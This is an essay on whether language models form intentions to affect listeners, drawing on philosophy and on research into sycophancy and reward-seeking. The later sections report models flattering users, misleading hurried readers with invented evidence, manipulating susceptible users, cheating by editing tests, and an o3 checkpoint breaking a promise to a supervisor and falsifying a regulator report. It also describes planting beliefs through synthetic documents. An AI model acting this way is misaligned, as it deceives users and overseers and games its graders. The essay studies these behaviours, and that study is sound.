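The philosopher Iwan Williams goes property by property in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, and explained the argument in an interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. He doesn't claim that philosophers agree on a definition. He takes five properties that they often associate with intentions, leaning heavily on Bratman:

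1. Directive function: a belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to fit the fridge, while an intention to put beer there is supposed to make the fridge fit it.
2. Distality: people can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
3. Abstraction: a dancer may intend an exact series of movements, but someone who intends to get a well-paid job has left almost everything open.
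4. Commitment: an intention settles a choice between competing desires, fits with the person's other intentions and doesn't lapse without a reason.
5. Planning: someone who intends to go abroad next summer has to work out how to get there, and turns down other plans for those weeks.

A state might have only some of these properties, or have them only to a degree. Williams thinks reporting which ones it has may be more informative than forcing a yes-or-no answer.

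### Function vectors

One of his two candidates comes from work by Eric Todd and colleagues. If you give a language model the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by "up", it answers "down" without any instruction to find opposites. Todd and colleagues wanted to know what inside the model represents the task.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe how the researchers computed a function vector, a list of numbers that stands for whatever a set of examples has in common. Attention heads are the components of a model that carry information from one word to another. The researchers looked for the heads that contributed most to success at the task, averaged each one's output across many examples, and added the averages together.

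If researchers give the model only the word "common", with no examples, and insert the vector for opposites, the model answers "rare". Other vectors make it translate into Spanish or name a country's capital. Williams and Bayne add that intervening on a vector can interrupt a task, and that the effects hold across a wide range of texts. They suggest that function vectors may therefore guide action somewhat as intentions do. Inserting the vector for opposites makes the model produce an opposite, so the vector does more than register that the text contains opposites.

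The internal states that guide a model's behaviour seem to be limited in how abstract they can be. Opiełka (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found stable internal representations of concepts like "antonym" that could guide a model's behaviour, but none for "previous" and "next". A model could also represent the right concept and still answer wrongly. This is a weaker objection to functional intentions, since people often intend things and fail.

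None of these tasks involves a listener, which is a bigger problem for the weak claim. A model can find the opposite of "common" whether or not anyone reads the answer. For a test that involves a listener, researchers could look for a vector for reassuring people and insert it while a model reads the weak essay. Praise alone wouldn't show much, because a vector for writing praise would produce it too. A better test would use the writer who says that compliments make her suspicious. The vector would look like an aim to reassure her if it made the model more restrained, and more like an instruction about wording if the model kept praising her essay.

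### Williams's verdict

The other candidate is the output feature, an internal representation that pushes a model towards a particular output. Researchers at Anthropic found one for "rabbit" that was active before Claude began the line of verse it would end with that word. Williams's assessment of the two candidates is roughly this:

| Property | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|
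| Directive function | Some evidence, with complications | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality | Fairly good, over short distances | Fairly good, over short distances |
| Abstraction | Fairly good | Fairly good |
| Commitment | Weak | Weak |
| Planning | Hardly studied | Fairly good |

Friedman and Duede report that the evidence for planning covers content at least ten tokens ahead, a short distance compared with the plans people make over years.

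Directive functions are hard to attribute to a model's states, partly because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. A function vector active at that stage isn't directing any output yet and may only be describing the text. The word "function" is also ambiguous. In a thin sense, a state's function is whatever it causes in the larger system. In a richer sense, often called proper function, it is the effect for which the state was selected, as hearts were selected for pumping blood. Whether a model's states have directive functions in the richer sense depends on how developers trained the model.

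The states match intentions least well on commitment. When "rabbit" is active, rival endings such as "habit" are active too, and they all have some influence on the words in between. A random draw then picks the final word. Williams contrasts this with human intentions, which rule out the alternatives. He thinks the problem may be fundamental, because these networks always have many features active together and biasing the output is enough for the task.

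The abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page calls the result "mixed". The page also lists *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, a more optimistic paper by Williams, Nina Rajcic and others. It argues that three kinds of intention, each of which philosophers have thought necessary for being an artist, may all arise in at least some generative models.

If Williams is right about commitment, evidence from inside the network gives some support to Stone and Stojnić's doubts about it. Friedman and Duede aren't convinced, because people keep fallback options too. Someone with a plan B often carries out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open, so an unchosen option can shape what a committed person does. Friedman and Duede question whether a model that leans towards one rhyme while keeping another available is so different.

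A language model's backup rhyme may differ from a person's backup plan. People usually turn to a backup because something has gone wrong with their first plan, but a model can end its line on "habit" when nothing was wrong with "rabbit", because random sampling happened to pick it. Researchers could test whether the model has a real backup by making the favoured ending unusable halfway through the line. If it does, it should switch to the other ending and adjust the remaining words to fit.

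### Can a list replace behaviour?

Friedman and Duede also object to identifying beliefs or intentions by finding an internal state and checking whether it matches a list of properties. They think only behaviour in many different settings can rule out the alternatives.

Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on for now. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, without believing it. Both states guide what she says and both have to be reasonably consistent, so these two criteria can't distinguish them. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence. To find out which state a model has, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what it does.

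They borrow another example from neuroscience, in which scientists had to understand an animal's behaviour before they knew what to look for inside it. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with each other when they meet, and scientists mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that broad signals mostly come from other fish, while narrow ones come from prey. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

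Behavioural evidence seems the right place to start, but it isn't sufficient, as the grid experiments in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* showed. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recommend combining controlled behavioural experiments with interventions on a model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein defend looking inside models by pointing out that we have far less behavioural evidence about them than about people, but perfect access to their internals. Friedman and Duede doubt that this access is enough, though they don't want the internal work to stop. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether behavioural or internal evidence should take priority.

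### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think that a child can learn to assert things gradually, rather than at one moment, much as she learns to walk. A child who can take a few wobbly steps isn't quite a walker, but it would be odd to say that she can't walk at all. Similarly, when someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", she seems to be doing what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. But she may only half understand her words, have a limited grasp of other minds and care little about her reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne call this in-between stage proto-assertion.

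Williams and Bayne put chatbots in the same category as toddlers, that of proto-assertion. They argue that most objections to chatbot assertion show only that chatbots have some of the relevant features in part. A chatbot may understand many concepts incompletely and have states, such as function vectors, that resemble intentions in some ways. It may be unreliable at reasoning about other minds, but perhaps proto-assertion needs only some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs. Williams and Bayne suspect that toddlers are closer than chatbots to full assertion.

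Butlin and Viebahn's self-cleaning thermometer is a problem for this view, because it responds when people report its errors and so might also count as a proto-asserter. Williams and Bayne agree that it has a much weaker claim to be one than a child does. It can't defend or explain its readings, doesn't switch between informing, joking and asking questions, and has no abstract states resembling beliefs or intentions. Williams and Bayne think that if engineers added all of these features, we would become less confident in denying that it was at least a proto-asserter.

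That is a reasonable answer, but "in between" can describe very different cases. A toddler who shouts "book!" until someone reads to her has few words but clearly aims to affect her listener, whereas a chatbot can defend a claim for pages and it is still unclear whether it has such an aim. Most of the features that distinguish the chatbot from the thermometer are features of skilful speech, and a system could have many of them without trying to affect anyone. Proto-assertion may therefore be the right category for a chatbot's flattery, but that would not settle whether the weak claim is true.

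Another compromise treats the chatbot as speaking for somebody else. Williams and Bayne discuss Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. He is responsible for the request, although she says the words. But in most conversations with a chatbot, nobody has the father's role. For example, no one at OpenAI had a view about Guinzburg's essay when ChatGPT called it stunning. If OpenAI had left ChatGPT to decide what to say on the company's behalf, ChatGPT would have needed the abilities that are in dispute.

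### Speakers inside the model

A language model's training text is full of people with aims, which suggests a different owner for the intention. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes two claims about models that predict text:

1. They sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and of other people mentioned in it.
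2. These representations then influence what the model writes in the way that a speaker's own state influences what the speaker says.

To illustrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. Some believe the statements on list A, some believe those on list B, and some believe all the statements on both lists, including those that contradict each other. Each article has one author and contains ten statements. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote each one.

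The network's own articles were split almost evenly among the three kinds of author, so collectively they contradicted one another. But a probe identified the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. That is close to the best possible accuracy if each token is one statement and the lists don't overlap. An author who believes everything draws from each list half the time, so one in 16 of that author's articles will open with five statements from the same list. Even a perfect guesser would get those articles wrong, and they make up one in 48 of all articles, or about 2%.

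Andreas then started the network in the average state for A-type articles, and it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. This supports the second claim, because changing the representation of the author changed the text.

Larger networks trained on real text show something similar. Alec Radford and colleagues trained one on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted this for film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions whose most common answer online is wrong. Telling a model that the answers came from a careful Professor Smith raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%. Putting conspiracy theories in the prompt lowered it to below 20%.

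Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with communicative intentions, since it has no stable view even of its toy world. In the right state, it can act like one of the authors whose text it was trained on. It doesn't start out imitating any particular author, but a few randomly chosen words may suggest one, and the rest of the text then has to fit that author.

This evidence does not show an aim directed at a listener. The encyclopedia's authors only list what they believe. The unit in the review network tracks a favourable or unfavourable attitude, and nobody tested whether it also tracked a wish to persuade shoppers. Andreas acknowledges that the experiments reveal only limited aspects of belief, desire and intention. He defines a communicative intention as a representation of information that will get other agents to do something the speaker wants. This definition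 leaves out Grice's recognition condition, so even evidence that fully met it would support only the weak claim.

It also matters whom the simulated speaker is addressing. When a base model continues a letter of complaint to a landlord, the aim it represents concerns a landlord who may not exist. In a chat, the simulated speaker is addressing the actual user who reads the reply. If a represented aim to please "the user" controls the words and adjusts to what the user says about herself, it meets the weak claim's requirements. We might say that the aim belongs to the character, but the user would still be flattered.

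### Characters in a game

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, but that people treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. The text is a prop that prompts the user to imagine someone speaking, as a doll prompts a child to imagine a baby.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought this was delusional, though she may just have wanted privacy. Mallory replies that she didn't need to believe in DOCTOR, just as a theatregoer can weep at a character's death without believing in the character.

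People can learn facts through such games. We "ask" a calculator for a sum and trust its "answer" because its outputs are reliably correct. Mallory thinks we learn from chatbots in much the same way, though how much we should trust a chatbot depends on how it works.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's view makes chatbots and calculators too alike. On his view, a better chatbot is a more convincing prop, and its character is no more real than a calculator's. Williams and Bayne think advanced chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance as well as in appearance. They also see a tension in his comparison between make-believe and scientific modelling. If every scientific model is a fiction in his sense, then calling chatbots fictional speakers no longer distinguishes them from literal speakers.

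Andreas's experiments strengthen this objection. A child can decide that the doll is hungry, and nothing inside the doll conflicts with that. But if changing one internal state makes a network write consistently as a different author, part of the character is in the network whether or not anyone is pretending. Mallory limits his theory to the systems of his time and allows that later ones might have intentions. He also distinguishes what a network represents from what its text means. Fictionalism may therefore describe well what the writer is doing when she enjoys the praise, even if something in the chatbot is aimed at affecting her.

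### What preference training adds

If a base model can already represent a flatterer's aim, preference training might create a new aim or just make one simulated speaker the default. In early 2026 Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed the persona selection model, which favours the second. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, models learn in pretraining to simulate many people and characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *R²A* (2026) adds that the conversation helps determine which character appears.

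The formula for the best preference-trained model allows for both selecting a speaker and changing one. Suppose the base model simulates a flatterer, who praises weak essays 90% of the time, and a critic, who praises them 10% of the time. If the flatterer has a 37.5% share of the answers, praise makes up 40% overall, as in the original example. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), so for each speaker

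new share ∝ old share × the average of exp(r/β) over that speaker's answers.

With a multiplier of 7.39 for praise and 1 for candour, the averages are 6.75 for the flatterer and 1.64 for the critic. The middle column below shows the result, and the last column shows how to reach the same total by changing only how often each speaker appears.

| | Before training | Both speakers reweighted and altered | Speakers only reweighted |
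|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer's share | 37.5% | 71% | 91% |
| Flatterer praises | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Critic praises | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| Praise overall | 40% | 83% | 83% |

A critic who praises nearly half of all weak essays is hardly the same critic as before. But the optimum determines only the overall rate of 83%, so the finished chatbot's answers to this prompt can't show whether training selected a speaker, altered one, or did both.

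Several experiments suggest that selection is at least part of the explanation. *Story Imprinting* trained models on third-person stories about human characters, some of whom had odd habits, such as bringing up crows in response to a trigger. The Assistant picked up traits from the characters it resembled. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotion from base models as well as from instruction-tuned ones, so later training had rearranged this information without creating it. But this result is about recognising emotion, which is different from wanting to change how somebody feels.

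Preference training can change the character a model plays. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave three small open models 11 different personas, using written principles, preference comparisons and text in which the model reflected on itself. The models were already instruction-tuned, so this doesn't show what would happen to a base model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view on which the Assistant is made from fragments of many speakers and inherits its values from them. If so, the Assistant could have a combination of aims that no single person in the training text had, and it would be hard to tell whether preference training had created an aim or selected an existing one.

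*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its default Assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress. If an aim to please belongs to that persona, it may weaken or change when the model drifts. Such an aim would matter most in emotional conversations.

Williams's richer sense of "function" suggests another way preference training could contribute. In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts words that people have already written, so a state that would direct its writing may be a side effect. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so states that direct its writing could acquire the proper function of doing so. Direct preference optimisation is less clear-cut because it can use answers that other models wrote.

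An account that depends on history in this way faces an objection from Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*. He is concerned with meaning and reference, not intentions, and sorts the debate into five positions:

| Position | Grasps relations between words | Refers to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Only syntax | No | No |
| Only relations between words | Yes | No |
| World models | Yes | Yes, because its internal structure resembles the world's |
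| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because of its causal links to people's use of words |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |

Søgaard rejects the chatbots-only position, which he attributes to Patrick Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière. He considers a base model already so good at dialogue that feedback changes none of its parameters. The resulting chatbot is identical to the base model, but on this position only the chatbot's words refer to anything. If people copied both models and shared them online, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, although no test could tell them apart. Søgaard finds this absurd and prefers a sixth position, on which both kinds of model refer to the world, partly through internal structure and partly through links to people.

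A functional intention is an internal state with a certain role, so two identical networks in the same conversation either both have it or both lack it. Preference training can therefore add a functional intention only by changing the network. Someone who defines functions by history could instead accept that only one of the two networks has the intention because their histories differ, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money.

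Millière and Buckner describe the wider debate as polarised, with no agreed way to settle it, but they reject the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, which they call the redescription fallacy. They also describe base models as good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation. A base model might therefore represent a speaker who wants to please but stop representing that speaker a few lines later, while a preference-trained chatbot might keep the aim throughout the conversation. Researchers could test this by giving both models the same conversation with a writer who reveals halfway through that she distrusts compliments, then comparing what changes in their answers and in the internal states that produce them.

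## Does training select for effects on people or for features of text?

A chatbot that keeps trying to please the writer for a whole conversation may have learned to affect people, or it may have learned to write the sort of thing raters like, which often looks the same. On the *effect hypothesis*, preference training strengthens states that steer towards a change in a person, such as the writer believing that her essay is strong. On the *style hypothesis*, it strengthens habits of wording and content, which may depend on the prompt in complicated ways but not on an estimate of what anyone will think.

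The two hypotheses usually predict the same answer, because words that raters liked tend to please and convince listeners too. They come apart when pleasing words would fail to produce the belief. It also matters whose reaction the model is steering towards, since the grader that scores an answer may want something different from the listener who reads it. For the weak essay, the predictions are:

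| Situation | Habit of praising | Aim at the writer's belief | Aim at the grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer says compliments make her suspicious | Praise | Restraint | Whatever the model thinks scores best |
| The writer takes "stunning" as a polite insult | "Stunning" | A different word | Whatever the model thinks scores best |
| The model learns that graders now reward candour | Praise | Praise | Candour |

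The table has no column for raters because they finished their work before the conversation began. A model could aim at an imagined rater, but that would count as aiming at a grader.

A long enough list of habits can produce the behavior in any single row, so the best evidence comes from situations that training probably didn't cover, or from experiments that change only what the model believes.

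### Agreement and praise

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested. The chatbots judged an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it, and they often apologised and changed a correct answer when the user questioned it. The researchers also found that, in the comparisons used for preference training, agreeing with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Optimising against a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning.

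These chatbots were doing more than repeating stock phrases, because they reviewed the same argument differently depending on what the user had said. But a model could follow the rule "agree with the opinion in the prompt" by matching one piece of text to another, without representing what the user will believe afterwards. A learned style therefore explains the result as well as an intention to affect the user does.

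The most recent account of how preference training produces sycophancy is a mathematical one. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of change depends on whether agreeing with the user goes together with high reward in the starting model's answers. The central step follows from the formula for the best preference-trained model. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger pressure from the reward, and p_λ(y) for the probability of answer y at that pressure. Take the logarithm of p_λ(y) and differentiate with respect to λ. The result is r(y) minus the average reward, so answers with above-average rewards become more common. Now let t(y) be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 if it doesn't. The frequency of the trait changes at the rate

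Σ p_λ(y) t(y) [r(y) − average reward] = Cov(t, r),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and the reward tend to occur together.

One group of raters liked warm comments and didn't care whether a comment praised the essay. Before training, 45% of the comments were warm, 40% contained praise, and 35% had both features. The covariance between praise and reward is 0.35 − 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.17, so praise becomes more common. If warm and plain comments had contained praise equally often, the covariance would have been zero and praise would have stayed at 40%, however strongly training favored warmth.

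*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the same effect with a toy model that chooses from a finite list of actions. The reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action. The researchers keep the reward function fixed and vary the correlation between that quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait becomes more common when the correlation is positive and less common when it is negative. If no action has the trait, its frequency can't change.

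This mathematics doesn't favour either hypothesis, because the trait could be a word, a tone, or the fact that an answer came from a process that estimates the listener's reaction.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o came closer to training on listeners' own reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It began withdrawing the update within days.

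Here the people who rated the answers were also the ones who had asked the questions. OpenAI said the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Flattery and encouragement of anger have little wording in common, so the model had learned something more general than giving compliments. But a rule such as "go along with the user's mood" would cover all of these cases. The model could follow that rule by recognising the user's mood, without predicting how its answer would change that mood.

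### Wrong answers that convince people

Sycophancy tests mostly measure what a model writes, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what readers came to believe. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about long passages or solved programming problems. Preference training made the models more convincing to these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

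The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to check. This affected people's beliefs, though nobody had asked for that. But an answer with plausible quotations and a consistent argument can convince hurried readers whether or not the process that wrote it aimed to convince them. A probe that detects models trained to mislead on purpose did not work on these models. That is weak evidence that something different was going on inside them, since a probe can fail for many reasons.

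Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, asked whether preference training breaks the link between what a model believes and what it claims. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care what the truth is. Their index is

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|.

The belief is the probability a model gives when asked directly, and the claim is what it tells the user. The index is near 1 when a model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs, and near 0 when the model is honest and its claims follow its beliefs. A model that reliably states the opposite of what it believes also scores near 0, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation between belief and claim.

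Preference training raised the index. In a simulated shop, an assistant that did not know whether a product had the feature a customer wanted became far more likely to say that it did, while its beliefs changed much less. This is consistent with the style hypothesis, on which the model has simply learned that positive descriptions score well. It is also consistent with the model trying to get the customer to buy and caring about nothing else. The index can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares the assistant's claims with the assistant's own beliefs and doesn't measure what the customer believes.

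Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took the listener's beliefs into account in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. In one of their conversations, a seller describes a house to a buyer who can't see it. After every message, another language model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature of the house, and the researchers compare those beliefs with the facts. They call the discrepancy belief misalignment.

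Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance of a garage and assumes that the seller tells the truth 95% of the time. If the seller says there is a garage, the buyer's estimate rises to 95%. The buyer's error then grows from 0.50 to 0.95 if the house has no garage, and shrinks to 0.05 if it has one. An older measure was based only on how far the buyer's belief moved, which is 0.45 in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish informing someone from misleading them.

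Belief misalignment agreed with people's judgements of deception better than the other measures the researchers tried. Across eight models, about 26% of turns were deceptive even when the instructions seemed harmless. Models that had been through RLHF deceived at an average rate of 43%, although a difference between averages doesn't show that RLHF caused more deception. Many of these models were pursuing a goal the prompt had given them, such as getting a buyer to visit a house.

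The researchers then used the listener's estimated beliefs as a reward in training across whole conversations, which reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. This answers part of Stone and Stojnić's complaint that rewards are assigned to texts, since this reward depends on what a listener would believe. However, the listener is simulated, so a program still calculates the belief from the text. A model might have learned to estimate the buyer's beliefs and correct them, or it might have learned to state each feature of the house plainly and leave nothing out, which also lowers measured deception.

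### Different words for different listeners

Chatbots trained on user approval can learn to treat gullible users differently from sceptical ones, which a model with only a general style would not do. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small chatbots on the approval of simulated users. The chatbots learned manipulative answers, such as encouraging a user with an addiction to take the drug. When only 2% of the users responded well to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

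Of the older results, this is the hardest to explain as a matter of style. The same chatbot gave good advice to most people and dangerous advice to the few who would reward it, so it had learned to tell listeners apart by their likely reactions, though only from signs in what they wrote. A network that has learned "when a user writes like this, answer like that" will target susceptible people as accurately as one that predicts what they will feel. To tell these two kinds of network apart, the experimenters would need users who write like susceptible people but reveal, in a way that never occurred in training, that manipulation won't work on them.

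The researchers also tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Switching methods when one is blocked is one sign of an intention, but this switch happened over further rounds of training, which can produce behavior that gets past the filter without the model trying to get past it.

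In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) made models compete for simulated audiences while prompting them to stay faithful to the facts. In a sales task, a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In an election, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

One of the two training methods reinforced only the winning messages. The other also trained the model to predict what audience members had thought of each message, which ordinary preference training does not deliberately do. However, the model may not use those predictions when it writes. Exaggerated claims win votes from a simulated audience, so reinforcing the winning messages would make exaggeration more common even if the model learned it only as a style.

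All these experiments change the reward or the listener's text and then look at what the model writes. Finding out what the model is aiming at requires changing its beliefs while keeping its input text the same.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to do this for beliefs about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, so getting high rewards is not enough to count. If one model writes good code because it wants to help, and another does so because it thinks good code scores well, nobody can tell them apart while the grader rewards good code.

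The obvious test is to add a sentence to the prompt about what the grader likes, but this is unreliable because capable models often treat the sentence as a possible trick. In a similar case, a user asked one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from partway through training) for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The checkpoint gave an even number. In another case, a model wrote that it would side with the user because graders would reward that.

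So the researchers changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated an invented fact as true, such as that OpenAI's graders reward a certain style of code. Training a model to predict these documents tends to make it treat the fact as true. The documents described only what graders or other parties wanted and never showed a model acting on it, because the model being trained might have copied the behaviour.

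Teaching a single belief turned out not to be enough. A model that learns that graders like double quotation marks may conclude that users like them too, and use them to be helpful. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader (G) prefers a feature f and another party (D) prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

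grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

If the first copy uses double quotes in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the other party influences the model more than the grader does. A gap of zero could mean that neither influences it or that both influence it equally.

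The other party was users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, or, as a control, a fictional European law. The researchers used three features of code that hardly matter to anyone: which type of quotation marks it uses, which of two ways it builds a list, and which of two ways it handles errors. For most results, they converted each rate into log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), before subtracting. This stops the gap from shrinking just because a feature was already very common or very rare.

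To check the method, they first trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's tendencies.

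### What reinforcement learning did to o3

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 altered copies, covering every combination of two parties, one feature and one direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The grader's influence grew over the run, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. The gap changed comparatively little in comparisons that left the grader out, such as users against leadership, so the later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents or more obedient in general. The grader's influence rose strongly on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the rise was smaller and less certain on the other two.

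Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. One pair of documents taught a checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other pair taught the reverse. The checkpoint then faced a task it could finish only with a certain editing tool, but had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

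| Checkpoint | Breaks promise: grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the model believed graders want the task finished than when it believed they want honesty, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and nearly 70 for the late one (log-odds gaps of about 0.7 and 4.2). The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that graders want the task finished hardly changed its behavior. The belief that graders want honesty made it honest, even though the same documents described its developers as wanting the opposite. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

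The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, and Redwood had independently judged that this model learned to cheat less readily. The documents had never mentioned editing tests, so both models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them. These figures cover one feature of code on short tasks.

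Neither a fixed style nor a habit triggered by the prompt can explain these results. The two copies began as the same model and were given the same tasks and prompts, and they behaved differently because they had learned different things about the grader. Training on documents might have changed the copies in unintended ways, and the researchers did not compare them broadly with the originals. But such changes would not easily explain a gap that grows over the run only when the grader is one of the parties.

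Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside other models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader it never mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The suppression is a causal intervention on something like an aim, so the result makes it harder to argue that training on scores can produce only habits of wording.

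### A grader is not a listener

The o3 results bear only indirectly on the weak claim, which is about effects on the listener. Most of the evidence comes from coding tasks, and a program that runs tests has no beliefs to influence. A model that uses double quotes because it thinks the grader likes them is aiming at a property of its text. In that sense, the experiment combines the two hypotheses, because the model has a functional aim and that aim is to produce the right kind of text.

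In the promise test, the late checkpoint misled its listener, the supervisor. In one transcript it described its plan as "explicit deception". But the task required the promise, so the supervisor's false belief may have been a side effect of getting the task done. Under Ward and colleagues' causal definition, the model intended that belief only if guaranteeing it in some other way would have made the false promise unnecessary. The researchers did not test this, though they could have done so by telling the model that the supervisor was already satisfied and needed no promise.

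An ordinary chatbot also may not resemble the o3 checkpoints, which came from a single run of a single model, without safety training. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations and not in others. They suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users when it chats, yet reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

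The experiment provides some evidence about users, because comparing users with the fictional law measures how far a model follows what it believes users want when the grader isn't involved. If this run had been teaching o3 to care more about users, the gap between users and the law should have grown noticeably, as the grader's did, but it changed comparatively little. This is unsurprising for training on checkable problems, which no user reads, and it provides little evidence about training on people's preferences.

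### When training favours an aim over a habit

Turner argued that reward need not become a model's goal, but o3 shows that it can become something close to one. Theorists have therefore begun to ask when this happens. One reason to expect it, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, is that seeking reward is a simple goal that a model can pursue directly. A model that wants something else first has to work out that scoring well will help it get there, while a reward-seeker only has to work out what scores well.

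The forum post *Physics of RL* gives a toy model of this question. In each training environment, a model either reasons about the grader or relies on a local habit. Each approach has a success rate that improves with practice, and training makes the more successful approach more common. Both can eventually succeed every time, so the outcome depends on which gets ahead early. Reasoning about the grader can get ahead because it works better from the start or because the model improves at it faster.

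When a model trains in many environments, what it learns in one can carry over to others. A trick for passing one kind of coding test is no use for writing a summary, but working out what the grader is checking may help with both. As an invented example, suppose the odds that a model reasons about the grader start at 1 to 1,000. In every environment, this reasoning works better until the model learns a local habit, specific to that environment, that works as well. Suppose that by then the odds of reasoning about the grader have doubled everywhere. After one environment the odds are 2 to 1,000, and the model relies mostly on the local habit. After ten they are 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. After fifteen they are 33 to 1.

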